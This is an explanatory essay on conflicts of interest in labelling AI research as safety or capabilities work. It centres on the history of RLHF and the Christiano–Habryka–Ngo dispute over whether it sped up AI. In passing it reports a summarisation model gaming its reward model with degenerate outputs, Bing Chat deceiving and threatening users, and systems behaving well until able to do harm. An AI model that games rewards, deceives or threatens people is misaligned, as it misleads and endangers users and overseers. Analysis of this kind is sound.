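# Conflicts of interest in judging whether AI research is safety or capabilities work

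## What a conflict of interest is, and what is being judged

People who work on AI often classify research as alignment or capabilities. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend or value, while capabilities research makes them able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Safety research is a broader term than alignment that also includes evaluating models and preventing misuse. The classification matters most to people who think powerful AI could do great harm, because they want safety to stay ahead of capabilities. But many of the people who classify research have a stake in the result. They draw salaries from AI companies, own shares in them, depend on funders who do, or need publications and a good reputation in the field. The question is whether those interests bias their judgments, and how anyone could tell.

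A hypothetical researcher works at a frontier lab and holds shares in it. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Her team has found a way to make a model check its own reasoning for errors, which makes it easier to supervise and also better at programming, a skill customers pay for. Her manager asks whether the project belongs on the list of safety work. She knows the project better than anyone outside the company, and her shares will gain value if it goes ahead and sells.

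### Primary and secondary interests

Doctors and medical researchers have argued about positions like hers since the 1980s. They usually start from the political theorist Dennis Thompson's 1993 definition of a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). The primary interest is whatever the job exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The secondary interest is usually financial gain.

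In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, kept most of this definition but changed the verb. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that "creates a risk" of undue influence. So a conflict exists whether or not anybody gives way to it, and finding one means judging the situation rather than the person. If money does distort somebody's judgement, the committee classes that as something else, such as misconduct or kickbacks, which call for other procedures. Lemmens and Singer (1998) write in *Bioethics for clinicians* that there is nothing inherently unethical in finding oneself in a conflict of interest, and that what matters is whether one recognises it and what one does next.

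Besides money, the committee's list of secondary interests includes professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends, students and colleagues. Rules concentrate on money because officials can count it, not because it corrupts more than the other interests do. This matters for AI because a researcher who owns no shares may still have built her career on the claim that her line of work makes AI safer.

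People accused of a conflict of interest tend to answer that they should be judged by their decisions, not their finances. The committee replies that outsiders can seldom tell what someone's motives are, that most people affected by a decision cannot assess it, and that those who can may be able to do so only after the harm is done. Many research decisions are also close calls, with plausible reasons on several sides.

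The committee also ranks conflicts by severity. The risk of undue influence grows with the size of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. The possible harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent reviews it. Standard methods leave less room for influence, but none exists for deciding what counts as safety work, so the lab researcher's conflict is relatively severe. Barring her from taking part might still be a mistake. The committee would let a scientist who holds the patent on a promising discovery help design an early trial of it if the trial needs knowledge that only that scientist has, and a lab could make the same case for its own staff.

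### What the label decides

Few projects are purely safety or purely capabilities work, and many researchers doubt that anyone can draw a line between the two. When a safety project also improves general AI capabilities, people in the field call the gain a capabilities externality. Most of them do not require the gain to be zero, but aim for differential progress, which means that the work advances safety more than capabilities.

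People can gain or lose from how research is classified. A grant-maker with a safety budget funds what it regards as safety work. A lab that has promised part of its computing power to safety teams must decide which teams qualify, and if it halts other work out of caution, a project labelled as safety may continue. The label can also affect researchers' reputations. TW123, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that much of the quarrel over "alignment" and "capabilities" is about whether somebody is a good person for doing the research, and so about whom to praise and where to tell people to work.

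The judge has a lot of freedom. Suppose a project finishes a safety method in month 32. The same work makes models cheaper to train, so a system powerful enough to need the method arrives in month 34. Everybody agrees on both dates, and the method is two months early. Whether the project helped still depends on what would have happened if nobody had done it.

Suppose the method would have come in month 38 without the project, and the system in month 36. Then the project brought safety forward by six months and capabilities by two. The method now comes two months before the system instead of two months after it, a gain of four months. This is differential progress, so the researcher can put the project on her list.

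Suppose that a university group was close behind and would have finished the method in month 33. The project then brought safety forward by only one month, and capabilities, as before, by two. It cut the method's lead over the dangerous system from three months to two, so it did harm, even though the project itself is the same. Or suppose instead that there was no such group, but a rival company was about to find the same saving in training costs. The capabilities gain was then coming anyway, so the project looks better than it did at the start.

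| Assumed world without the project | Method ready | System arrives | Safety brought forward | Capabilities brought forward | Change in the method's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else does either part | month 38 | month 36 | 6 months | 2 months | +4 months |
| A university group is close behind on the method | month 33 | month 36 | 1 month | 2 months | −1 month |
| A rival company finds the cost saving anyway | month 38 | month 34 | 6 months | 0 months | +6 months |

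With the system due in month 36, the break-even point for the university group is month 34. A judge must call the project harmful if she thinks the group would have finished in month 33, and useful if she thinks month 35. Any honest guess about a rival's progress could easily be off by more than two months, and nobody will be able to find out later which guess was right. A judge with a conflict of interest can therefore reach the answer that suits her without lying.

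The sums also give a month of safety and a month of capabilities equal weight. Someone might think each month of capabilities cancels out three months of safety, because every other safety team loses time as well. The six-and-two project would then come to zero. Someone who expects great benefits from faster AI may not count the two months as a harm at all.

TW123 would drop the label and instead ask how likely the research is to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and whether the market, governments or social status already reward it enough. Estimating the change in risk still requires the same guess about the counterfactual, so it leaves a biased judge the same latitude. An outsider can at least look into whether customers already pay for a result.

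### Four routes from an interest to a verdict

The most obvious way a conflict of interest can distort a judgment is through motivated reasoning, which means reaching a convenient conclusion by weighing the evidence unevenly, usually without noticing. For example, the researcher reads the university group's last paper, finds it weak, and estimates that the group will finish in month 38.

An interest can also act through selection. People who already believe that making powerful models safe requires building them are more likely to apply to a frontier lab and to stay there. The staff as a whole will then lean toward that view, even if each person judges sincerely.

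A conflict of interest can also affect which questions get studied. A company that pays for research on how to make models follow instructions, but none on whether to build the next model, will get honest answers only to the first question. Finally, a conflict can affect what researchers publish. A safety team may measure both the safety gain and the capabilities gain but release a paper about only the safety gain.

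A conflict of interest can affect research by different routes, which call for different remedies. Warning a researcher about her bias doesn't change who applied for the job, and even an unbiased researcher can't publish what her employer withholds.

### Evidence from lawsuits, drug trials and coin jars

The cleanest evidence for motivated reasoning comes from a mock lawsuit. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. They randomly assigned one student in each pair to play the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other to play the defendant. Before bargaining, each student guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same pages. Close guesses earned money or marks, so students had no incentive to guess too high or too low. In earlier experiments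 of this kind, plaintiffs' guesses had averaged almost twice defendants' guesses. In this one, plaintiffs in the 26 pairs that simply played the case guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average, a large gap given that the judge had awarded $30,560.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) traces the bias to selective evaluation of information. It also reports the bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, so the effect is not limited to students. In the team's earlier work, telling people about the bias changed nothing; they expected their opponent to show it and thought themselves immune. In the 1997 experiment, another 23 pairs had to write down the weaknesses of their own case first. The gap fell to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 per cent.

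This seems to apply rather well to AI. A lab researcher also reads a lot of mixed evidence from one side of an argument, but she does so for years and with more than a course grade at stake. The mock litigants had a judge, whereas nobody can rule on when a paper that was never written would have been finished. Even with rulings, Babcock and colleagues thought real litigants would need many disappointments in court before they blamed their own judgement. However, the experiment assigned roles at random, so the gap had to come from the role. People don't get jobs at AI companies that way, so if lab staff call more projects safety work than academics do, selection could account for all of the difference.

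Drug trials are the better guide to how conflicts of interest affect the choice of questions and the filtering of results. The effect of funding is easier to measure there because most trial reports declare who paid, and trials within one area are alike enough to compare, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers that make such comparisons, covering more than 8,000 trials. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions also agreed less often with their own results.

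The reviewers found no difference between industry trials and other trials on the usual quality checks, such as how researchers randomised patients or whether they reported outcomes selectively. Industry trials did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The reviewers therefore concluded that there is a bias which the standard checklists cannot explain. For example, a well-conducted trial can still compare the new drug with a treatment it was bound to beat. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the framing of questions, the design, the analysis and "spin" in the conclusions among the ways a sponsor can influence a study.

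Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. On reported harms, they had only four papers and found no clear difference. Sponsors were also not assigned at random. Companies may pay for trials of drugs they already have reason to think will work, and that alone would produce some of the pattern.

The figures themselves don't apply to AI, where judgments about what counts as safety work have no common measure of outcome and often no declared sponsor. The warning about checklists still applies. Every experiment in a safety paper can be careful even if none measures how much the method raised the model's general ability. A reviewer who checks those experiments will find nothing wrong.

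Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argue in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure, the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, can make biased advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment, in which 147 students played estimators or advisors. Estimators saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned money for accurately guessing its value. Advisors examined the jar closely and sent a suggestion. Some advisors earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in half of those groups the estimator received a printed note about this incentive under the suggestion.

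Advisors with no conflict suggested 82 cents more than they privately believed. With a hidden conflict the inflation was $3.32, and with a disclosed one $7.10. Estimators who read the disclosure discounted the advice somewhat more, but not nearly enough, and their average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69. Cain suggests that advisors exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount the advice, and because they feel free to exaggerate once they have given a warning. Estimators earned less after disclosure and advisors earned more, but both differences fell just short of conventional significance. The students had also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. A second experiment, with 261 people and the prices of real houses in Pittsburgh, avoided that flaw. Conflicted advisors again inflated more after disclosing, averaging $255,394, compared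 with $236,137 when they did not disclose.

Disclosing a conflict can also pressure the listener to follow the advice. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes a game in which conflicted advisors recommended the worse of two lotteries. Of the people who got this bad advice, 52 per cent followed it when the conflict stayed hidden and 81 per cent when the advisor disclosed the conflict. People who were told of the conflict trusted the advice less, but they did not want to seem to call the advisor corrupt. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict secretly or when people could choose in private.

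The evidence that disclosure is harmful is mixed. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that laboratory results conflict, and that some researchers expect feedback, sanctions and professional norms to reduce the bad effects outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker themselves think the experiments with encouraging results make it unrealistically obvious that the advisor is lying. In the field, according to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a Massachusetts disclosure law was followed by fewer prescriptions of several classes of drug. The federal law of 2012 barely changed average payments to prescribers, but it left fewer doctors receiving payments, and those doctors received larger ones.

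The coin jar experiment differs from AI research in one respect. Each estimator had a single advisor, whereas a paper from a frontier lab has thousands of readers, some of them hostile and most under no pressure to be polite. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people did discount conflicted advice when they also had a second, unconflicted opinion, but only if both sources were correctly labeled, the biased advice was clearly biased, and people received the two opinions together. The share-owning researcher's bias would shift a guess about somebody else's work by only two months, so it would be far from obvious.

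### The tobacco comparison

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compare large technology companies with the tobacco industry. They argue that companies in both industries fund research to look socially responsible, to influence events and decisions at the universities they fund, to shape what individual scientists study, and to find academics who will be useful to them. Most of this influence concerns which questions researchers study.

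In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compare AI companies with companies that faced regulation over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They write that those companies kept asking for more evidence to delay action, and they see a risk of the same with AI. The paper cites the Abdallas' finding that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some time worked for big technology companies or taken money or awards from them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the twenty organisations with the most accepted papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper also gives an example of a company filtering what it publishes. In 2023 users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes deceived and threatened them, and Microsoft never published a report on how this happened.

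Casper and colleagues make their sharpest charge against *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), which asked for strong evidence before governments commit to far-reaching rules. They say that five of its seventeen authors had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. In October 2024, the authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the article gave only their personal views. Casper and colleagues consider the note insufficient because it does not say what the affiliations are. Their complaint about disclosure seems fair, but it does not show that the affiliations influenced the argument, and some of the authors had no such ties.

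Funding that reaches most of a profession shows that conflicts of interest, in the committee's sense, are widespread, but not how often anyone gave way to them. Historians of tobacco could also measure the distortion against the established fact that smoking causes cancer, while there is no settled answer to whether a given piece of AI research was good for safety on balance. Tobacco companies wanted to deny that their product was dangerous. The founders of OpenAI and DeepMind made safe AI part of their stated missions, and a company with such a mission may instead be tempted to admit the danger and count too much of its own work as reducing it.

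Drug companies may be a closer comparison to frontier AI labs than tobacco companies are. The Institute of Medicine's committee started from the observation that industry's ties with doctors and researchers have produced important new tests and treatments. Cigarettes have no comparable benefit. Alignment research at a frontier lab may likewise be both useful and slanted, and finding one would not be evidence against the other.

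## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: a safety method that made chatbots sell

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Researchers who worried about dangerous AI developed it at OpenAI and DeepMind from 2017, as a first step towards controlling systems more capable than any human. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF and which by one estimate had 100 million monthly users about two months later. Hardly anyone disputes that RLHF makes a chatbot behave better, but people disagree about whether that was worth the money and attention ChatGPT drew into AI, and about whether the researchers who thought so were fooling themselves.

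### How the training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. This makes it fluent, but it doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Given a question, it may continue with a list of similar questions, since many web pages contain such lists. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes which continuations the model tends to produce.

Developers have the model write two or more answers to the same prompt and pay people to pick the better one. They use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a score *r(x, y)*. If people preferred answer *y_w* to answer *y_l*, training reduces the loss

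$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the comparisons. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that a person would pick the first answer. If the reward model gives the preferred answer 2 and the other one 1, that probability is 73 per cent and the loss is 0.31. If it has the scores the wrong way round, the loss is 1.31.

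Then comes reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read each one. Developers maximise

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

averaged over prompts and the model's own answers. Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β sets how heavily drifting away from the original counts against the score.

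Without the penalty, training finds answers that the reward model scores highly even though they are bad. When OpenAI researchers trained a model to summarise text, human raters found that a little training against the reward model improved the summaries. After much more training, the raters judged the summaries to be worse, while the reward model's scores kept going up. Some of the over-trained summaries contained tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

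Suppose β is 0.1, and the reward model gives a sensible summary 1.5 and a "pls halp" summary 2. If the model being trained writes the "pls halp" summary 10,000 times as often as the original model did, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10,000, or 0.92, and the score falls to 1.08. The model writes the sensible summary about as often as before, so that summary still scores about 1.5, which is now the higher score.

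### From backflips to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano joined OpenAI after finishing a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and eventually ran its language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) dates his first post on the subject to 2015, before he joined OpenAI. He considered starting with feedback generated by a program, which would have been enough to show that a system could be trained with a practical number of judgements. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling.

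The result was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which Christiano wrote with five colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour to make. The safety reason for this approach was that nobody can write down a formula for a good backflip, let alone for what people want from a powerful AI system, and a system that optimises the wrong formula may do harm.

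Christiano meant to move on from RLHF quickly. He planned to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018. By the end of that year he wanted a prototype of iterated amplification, a scheme in which a person working with AI assistants oversees the training of a stronger AI. He says both timelines were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and wanted to go beyond RLHF through debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. His team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind.

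The team's next paper was *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), by Stiennon, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues. Language models usually learned to summarise through supervised learning, in which they imitated summaries written by people. The team objected that this teaches a model to copy people's faults too, when the aim is a good summary. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on human comparisons of summaries. Raters preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times its size. Christiano says the method seemed ready for production at this point, and some of the team began to deploy it.

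WebGPT, a version of OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web, followed in 2021. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, was working on it when Richard Ngo, a safety researcher from DeepMind, joined the company that year. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) remembers Schulman saying roughly that the work would help safety because a model that can look things up will be more honest. A colleague from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, commenting on Ngo's essay, remembers telling everybody involved that this was obviously not a good way to help alignment. The WebGPT paper gives a better reason. The model had to collect references for its answers, which makes it easier for people to check whether the answers are true, and a central problem for alignment is checking AI work that a person could not easily do alone.

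InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in January 2022, applied RLHF to the requests that customers were sending to GPT-3. The safety reason was that predicting the next word of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Jan Leike, who had taken over the alignment team from Christiano in 2021, worked on InstructGPT. Leike (2022), in *What is the alignment problem?*, calls a system capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. By this definition, a model that can summarise a text but rambles instead has an alignment problem, and fixing the rambling is alignment research even if the rambling is what customers were complaining about. Leike said that RLHF doesn't apply to tasks that humans find hard to evaluate, and that this harder problem was the one he cared about most.

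ChatGPT then combined the two projects. A researcher who was around the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", since it kept the question-and-answer format and RLHF training but dropped the unreliable browsing. Ngo has no strong memory of a safety argument for the launch. He expects the team thought somebody else would do it if they didn't.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano published his retrospective on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release and two years after he left OpenAI. He wrote that he still stood behind the work he did there from 2017 to 2020.

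He never expected RLHF to be enough. It fails when people can't tell good consequences from bad ones, or when a system behaves well until it's in a position to do damage. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had no interest in how the approach would fail later. It was hopeless to tell them that RLHF would not fix a speculative problem when nobody had built RLHF or seen the problem. Debate and similar proposals also need a reward model that learns from an expensive overseer, so RLHF's components would be useful in any case. And a safety community that avoided everything commercially useful might end up doing no engineering, and be bad at it when it mattered.

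Christiano thought the harm was small because RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He argued that supervised imitation worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up, so he expected their accidental contribution to be small too. He also thought it perverse to slow AI down by not teaching it to do what people want, and compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes would hurt more and the public would oppose new ones. He also argued that delay would create an overhang, meaning unused potential that could later allow a sudden jump in AI ability.

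In a footnote he added much later, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top ten. He thought he might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also said that not all RLHF work counts as alignment research, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. He conceded that most of the benefits he claimed would not be real if the whole approach turned out to be impractical for dangerous systems.

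### What ChatGPT owed to RLHF

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, was baffled. RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, Habryka wrote in the comments, and ChatGPT had just set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He put its effect at something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same. By his count a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and no other capabilities lab had built an RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. (GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, so the gap was nearer two and a half years, which helps his argument.)

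Christiano replied that ChatGPT became popular because it was a conversational assistant, it was easy for anyone to try, and the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought a version trained by supervised imitation of good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Habryka thought that writing enough good dialogues would have been much more work and would have given OpenAI less control over what the chatbot said, including whether it said anything controversial.

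Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the $10 billion than it seemed. Habryka was counting all AI investment in 2023, which he guessed was $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano readily agreed to an increase of 2 to 5 per cent on that. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka wanted to weight the money three to five times more heavily than other AI spending, because more of it would go directly towards general AI, and he saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. Both therefore accepted that there was some harm. It is hard to call a harm of a few weeks decisive either way, because nobody has estimated, in weeks or any other unit, how much RLHF did for safety.

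OpenAI had accidentally run something like an experiment on the value of RLHF. Its model text-davinci-002 used supervised training, and text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, used RLHF. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons that showed a real but modest difference. One commenter had found conversations with the older model unimpressive, but tried ChatGPT on its first day and thought it much better. Others pointed out that the two models may also have learned from different data. Text-davinci-002 had also learned from human feedback, because its supervised training used the outputs that human reviewers rated highest.

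Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing Chat, also known as Sydney, was a better test. He took its threats to users as a sign of what happens when a company uses the next best thing to RLHF, and judged the product economically unviable. But he was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Casper and colleagues criticised Microsoft's silence about the episode. Because of that silence, one of the best pieces of evidence in this argument is unusable.

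Christiano and Habryka disagreed about whether somebody else would have done the same work. Christiano thought that Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would pretty obviously have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was himself motivated by safety and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial success. DeepMind's history gives Habryka some support. People there had worked on RLHF since the 2017 paper, and in 2019 a few of them, including Ngo and Leike, were using it to train characters in virtual worlds to follow instructions. But by Ngo's account, DeepMind began a serious push towards large language models only after Irving arrived from OpenAI. Irving then led the work on Sparrow, DeepMind's RLHF chatbot. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said afterwards that he had expected it to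 fail because it seemed too easy, and that you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot, according to a book by Sebastian Mallaby that Ngo quotes. The people who built early RLHF assistants at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic therefore included people from the same small circle. That leaves no independent case to show that somebody else would have built one, though it doesn't prove that nobody would have.

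### Ngo's charge

Habryka argued that Christiano had misjudged the effects of RLHF, and Ngo argues that Christiano and many others stood to gain from doing so. In August 2026, Ngo wrote that people inside the AI companies had done "extremely motivated reasoning" about what would have happened without their work. Because the future could have gone many ways, anyone who wants a project to look useful can find a scenario in which it is. A judge has the same freedom when guessing how soon a rival team would have finished.

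Ngo includes himself, saying that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. While writing the essay, he looked up an old LessWrong post by Adam Shimi, one of the few to discuss whether the community should criticise AI companies, and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. This is unusually direct evidence of an interest changing a judgement, although it relies on his memory of his motive, and the judgement was a vote on a forum post.

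Ngo's evidence about Christiano is more indirect. For example, he quotes OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, which reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Christiano had claimed that supervised learning would have done nearly as well, but Ngo adds that the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning. If it had, the result would be very strong evidence against Christiano's claim.

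But *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, makes that claim about GPT-3 before any such training, not about the supervised model. It says the claim holds even when GPT-3 gets a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. The supervised 175-billion-parameter model appears in the chart Ngo cites because every model was scored by how often people preferred its answers to that model's. The paper did find that RLHF beat supervised training at the same size, which counts against Christiano, but that result doesn't involve the hundredfold difference in size.

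The researcher Beth Barnes had also objected to Ngo that InstructGPT was probably overfitted to the preferences of the people who rated it. Ngo at first thought this did not change his point much, but in the comments he conceded that it could greatly reduce the hundredfold figure. Ouyang and colleagues had tested for part of this problem and found that raters who had supplied none of the training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had. The summarisation paper would have been a better citation for Ngo, because it compares RLHF directly with supervised learning, its RLHF model beats a supervised one ten times its size, and Christiano was an author. Summarising Reddit posts isn't the same as holding a conversation, but by the autumn of 2020 Christiano's own team had published good evidence that RLHF could substitute for a great deal of scale.

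Ngo also finds it suspicious that the original version of the retrospective never mentioned ChatGPT or the InstructGPT result. He gives Christiano some credit for writing it, but thinks it reads as a defence of his past self. That may be right, but Christiano did discuss ChatGPT at length once Habryka raised it, and gave numerical estimates of its effect, which makes the omission less serious than if he had refused.

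Ngo's remaining complaint is that Christiano "conspicuously failed" to criticise OpenAI in public while he worked there, so people took his good reputation as a reason to trust the company. Ngo says he did no better himself. Inside the company, as Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed the push to scale up its language models. If he disagreed with his employer on so large a matter, he was not simply adopting whatever view suited it, though his public silence may still have helped the company.

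### The replies to Ngo

Sam Marks leads the Anthropic team that works on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. In the comments, Marks defended the decision to study RLHF before debate, arguing that researchers needed the simpler method as a baseline. If they had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have known whether the debating helped or whether the system had just benefited from human judgements, as it would have under plain RLHF. Marks said he would have made the same choices in Christiano's place.

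Ngo replied that asking whether a method works yields little information, and that he would rather see people study debate out of curiosity about how it behaves. This doesn't really answer Marks, since a curious person also needs a comparison. But researchers only need a baseline for debate in the laboratory, so Marks's argument justifies the robot backflips and the Reddit summaries and gives no reason to put RLHF into a product. The case for doing that has to rest on Christiano's point about learning engineering, which would have applied to almost anything OpenAI wanted to build.

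Marks acknowledges his conflict of interest. He told Ngo that he was probably a central example of the kind of person the essay was meant to persuade to do something else. He said he would change course if researchers like Christiano turned out to have made things worse, and asked for a careful analysis of whether they had. Ngo declined because the analysis would depend on counterfactuals that he thinks nobody can evaluate reliably, and he cares more about how far people were rationalising. Another commenter pointed out that one of the main ways to show that somebody rationalised is to show that the harms clearly outweighed the benefits, and Ngo agreed that he could not show this. He bases his case instead on arguments people made that seem skewed or that didn't change when the facts did.

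Critics have interests too. One commenter pointed out that Ngo's contrarian essays had won him a lot of approval, perhaps more than he had at OpenAI. Ngo accepted that people should be more sceptical of him because he recommends integrity when he already has money and prestige from working there. He is also promoting his own, rival kind of research.

The reply that influenced Ngo most was about Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A commenter noted that Yudkowsky had very much liked "the RLHF paper". Yudkowsky has been among the most pessimistic people in the field and never worked for a frontier lab, so he had no OpenAI salary to protect. Ngo called Yudkowsky's approval surprising and said it should noticeably update his model. He said it might move him a bit from thinking that RLHF went badly in a predictable way towards thinking it was a reasonable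 bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

Someone else then pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised the summarisation paper, not the original 2017 one, for its care about training too hard against the reward model. Yudkowsky explained that he was happy the researchers had realised that the method "breaks down if you load it too much" and had then measured how much. He was therefore praising the finding that "pls halp" came from. This is some evidence that a person with no stake in OpenAI could see good safety research in the project. It is weak evidence about whether he thought OpenAI should develop RLHF, and no evidence about his view of ChatGPT.

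### Would an unbiased researcher have done otherwise?

Commercial interest probably did not influence the work in 2017. There was hardly any chatbot business then, and most of Christiano's colleagues in machine learning thought the method impractical. OpenAI was still a non-profit and did not set up its profit-making company until 2019. Christiano did have a stake in his own idea, as nearly all researchers do, and he had a manager to please. The only recorded instance of an employer's taste changing the project is Amodei's preference for feedback from real people over feedback from a program. Using human feedback made the work more persuasive to other researchers and may also have made it more useful to OpenAI.

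By the end of 2020, the summarisation results were out, GPT-3 had paying customers, and Christiano himself thought the method looked ready for production. From then on, an unbiased safety researcher had to consider leaving RLHF to the people who wanted to sell it and working on the failures it would not fix. That option looks especially good if, as Christiano believes, others would have developed RLHF anyway. He left for theoretical research within months. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, later left for the same small alignment organisation. A commenter argued that these departures would be surprising if the two had mainly wanted important, prestigious jobs. Ngo answered that the benefits of staying at such a company diminish after a few years, so leaving is weak evidence against that motive. The people who stayed to build WebGPT and InstructGPT had more to gain from calling their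 work safety research, and Ngo's charge fits them better than it fits Christiano. It is still only a suspicion, and the WebGPT paper's argument for references shows that at least some of the project's safety reasoning was sound.

The most useful evidence would be what people said before ChatGPT came out. Habryka remembers two years of arguments in which defenders of RLHF told him that it probably would not happen without them and that it would not matter much commercially. Those claims are consistent, since companies had no reason to develop RLHF if there was no money in it. By 2023 the defence was that plenty of others would have done it. Somebody who switched to that defence just when the earlier one became embarrassing would look a lot like a motivated reasoner. Christiano said that his position "was and is" that someone else would probably do RLHF. Habryka allowed that he might be misremembering,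 but some of those conversations took place online and are dated, so someone could read them to check.

A related test is whether a person uses the same counterfactual for benefits as for harms. One of Ngo's commenters describes the failure as accounting fraud, in which people count the good effects of their work as additional and treat the bad ones as inevitable. Someone raised a version of this with Christiano in 2023, saying that if others would have done RLHF anyway, his work achieved nothing. He replied that doing things sooner matters, and he applied this to harms too, accepting that he had sped up AI a little. He was consistent in that sense, although the sizes of the benefit and the harm are still his own guesses.

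Evidence from people who faced a similar choice with different interests would also help. Jan Kulveit, of the Prague research group ACS, recalls that at a retreat in early 2023 the group discussed several easy ways to make language models more capable, including giving them room to think on a scratchpad. They wrote none of it up. Kulveit says that they got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though their funding has improved since. Because such difficulties can push researchers out of the field, a survey that found most alignment researchers in favour of work like RLHF would partly reflect who had been able to stay.

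Christiano, Irving and Leike all justified RLHF as a first step towards supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge for themselves. Ngo says the next step more or less never came. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research of that kind at OpenAI, and neither went very far. Christiano mentions one project from his time there, in which people used AI systems to solve parts of a task. Meanwhile the effort to put RLHF into production grew into a team of its own. Harder research often fails, so this is weak evidence about what anybody believed in 2017. It is better evidence about OpenAI, which by Ngo's account built a product on RLHF and made little headway with the harder research that was meant to follow.

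## Building frontier models in order to make them safe

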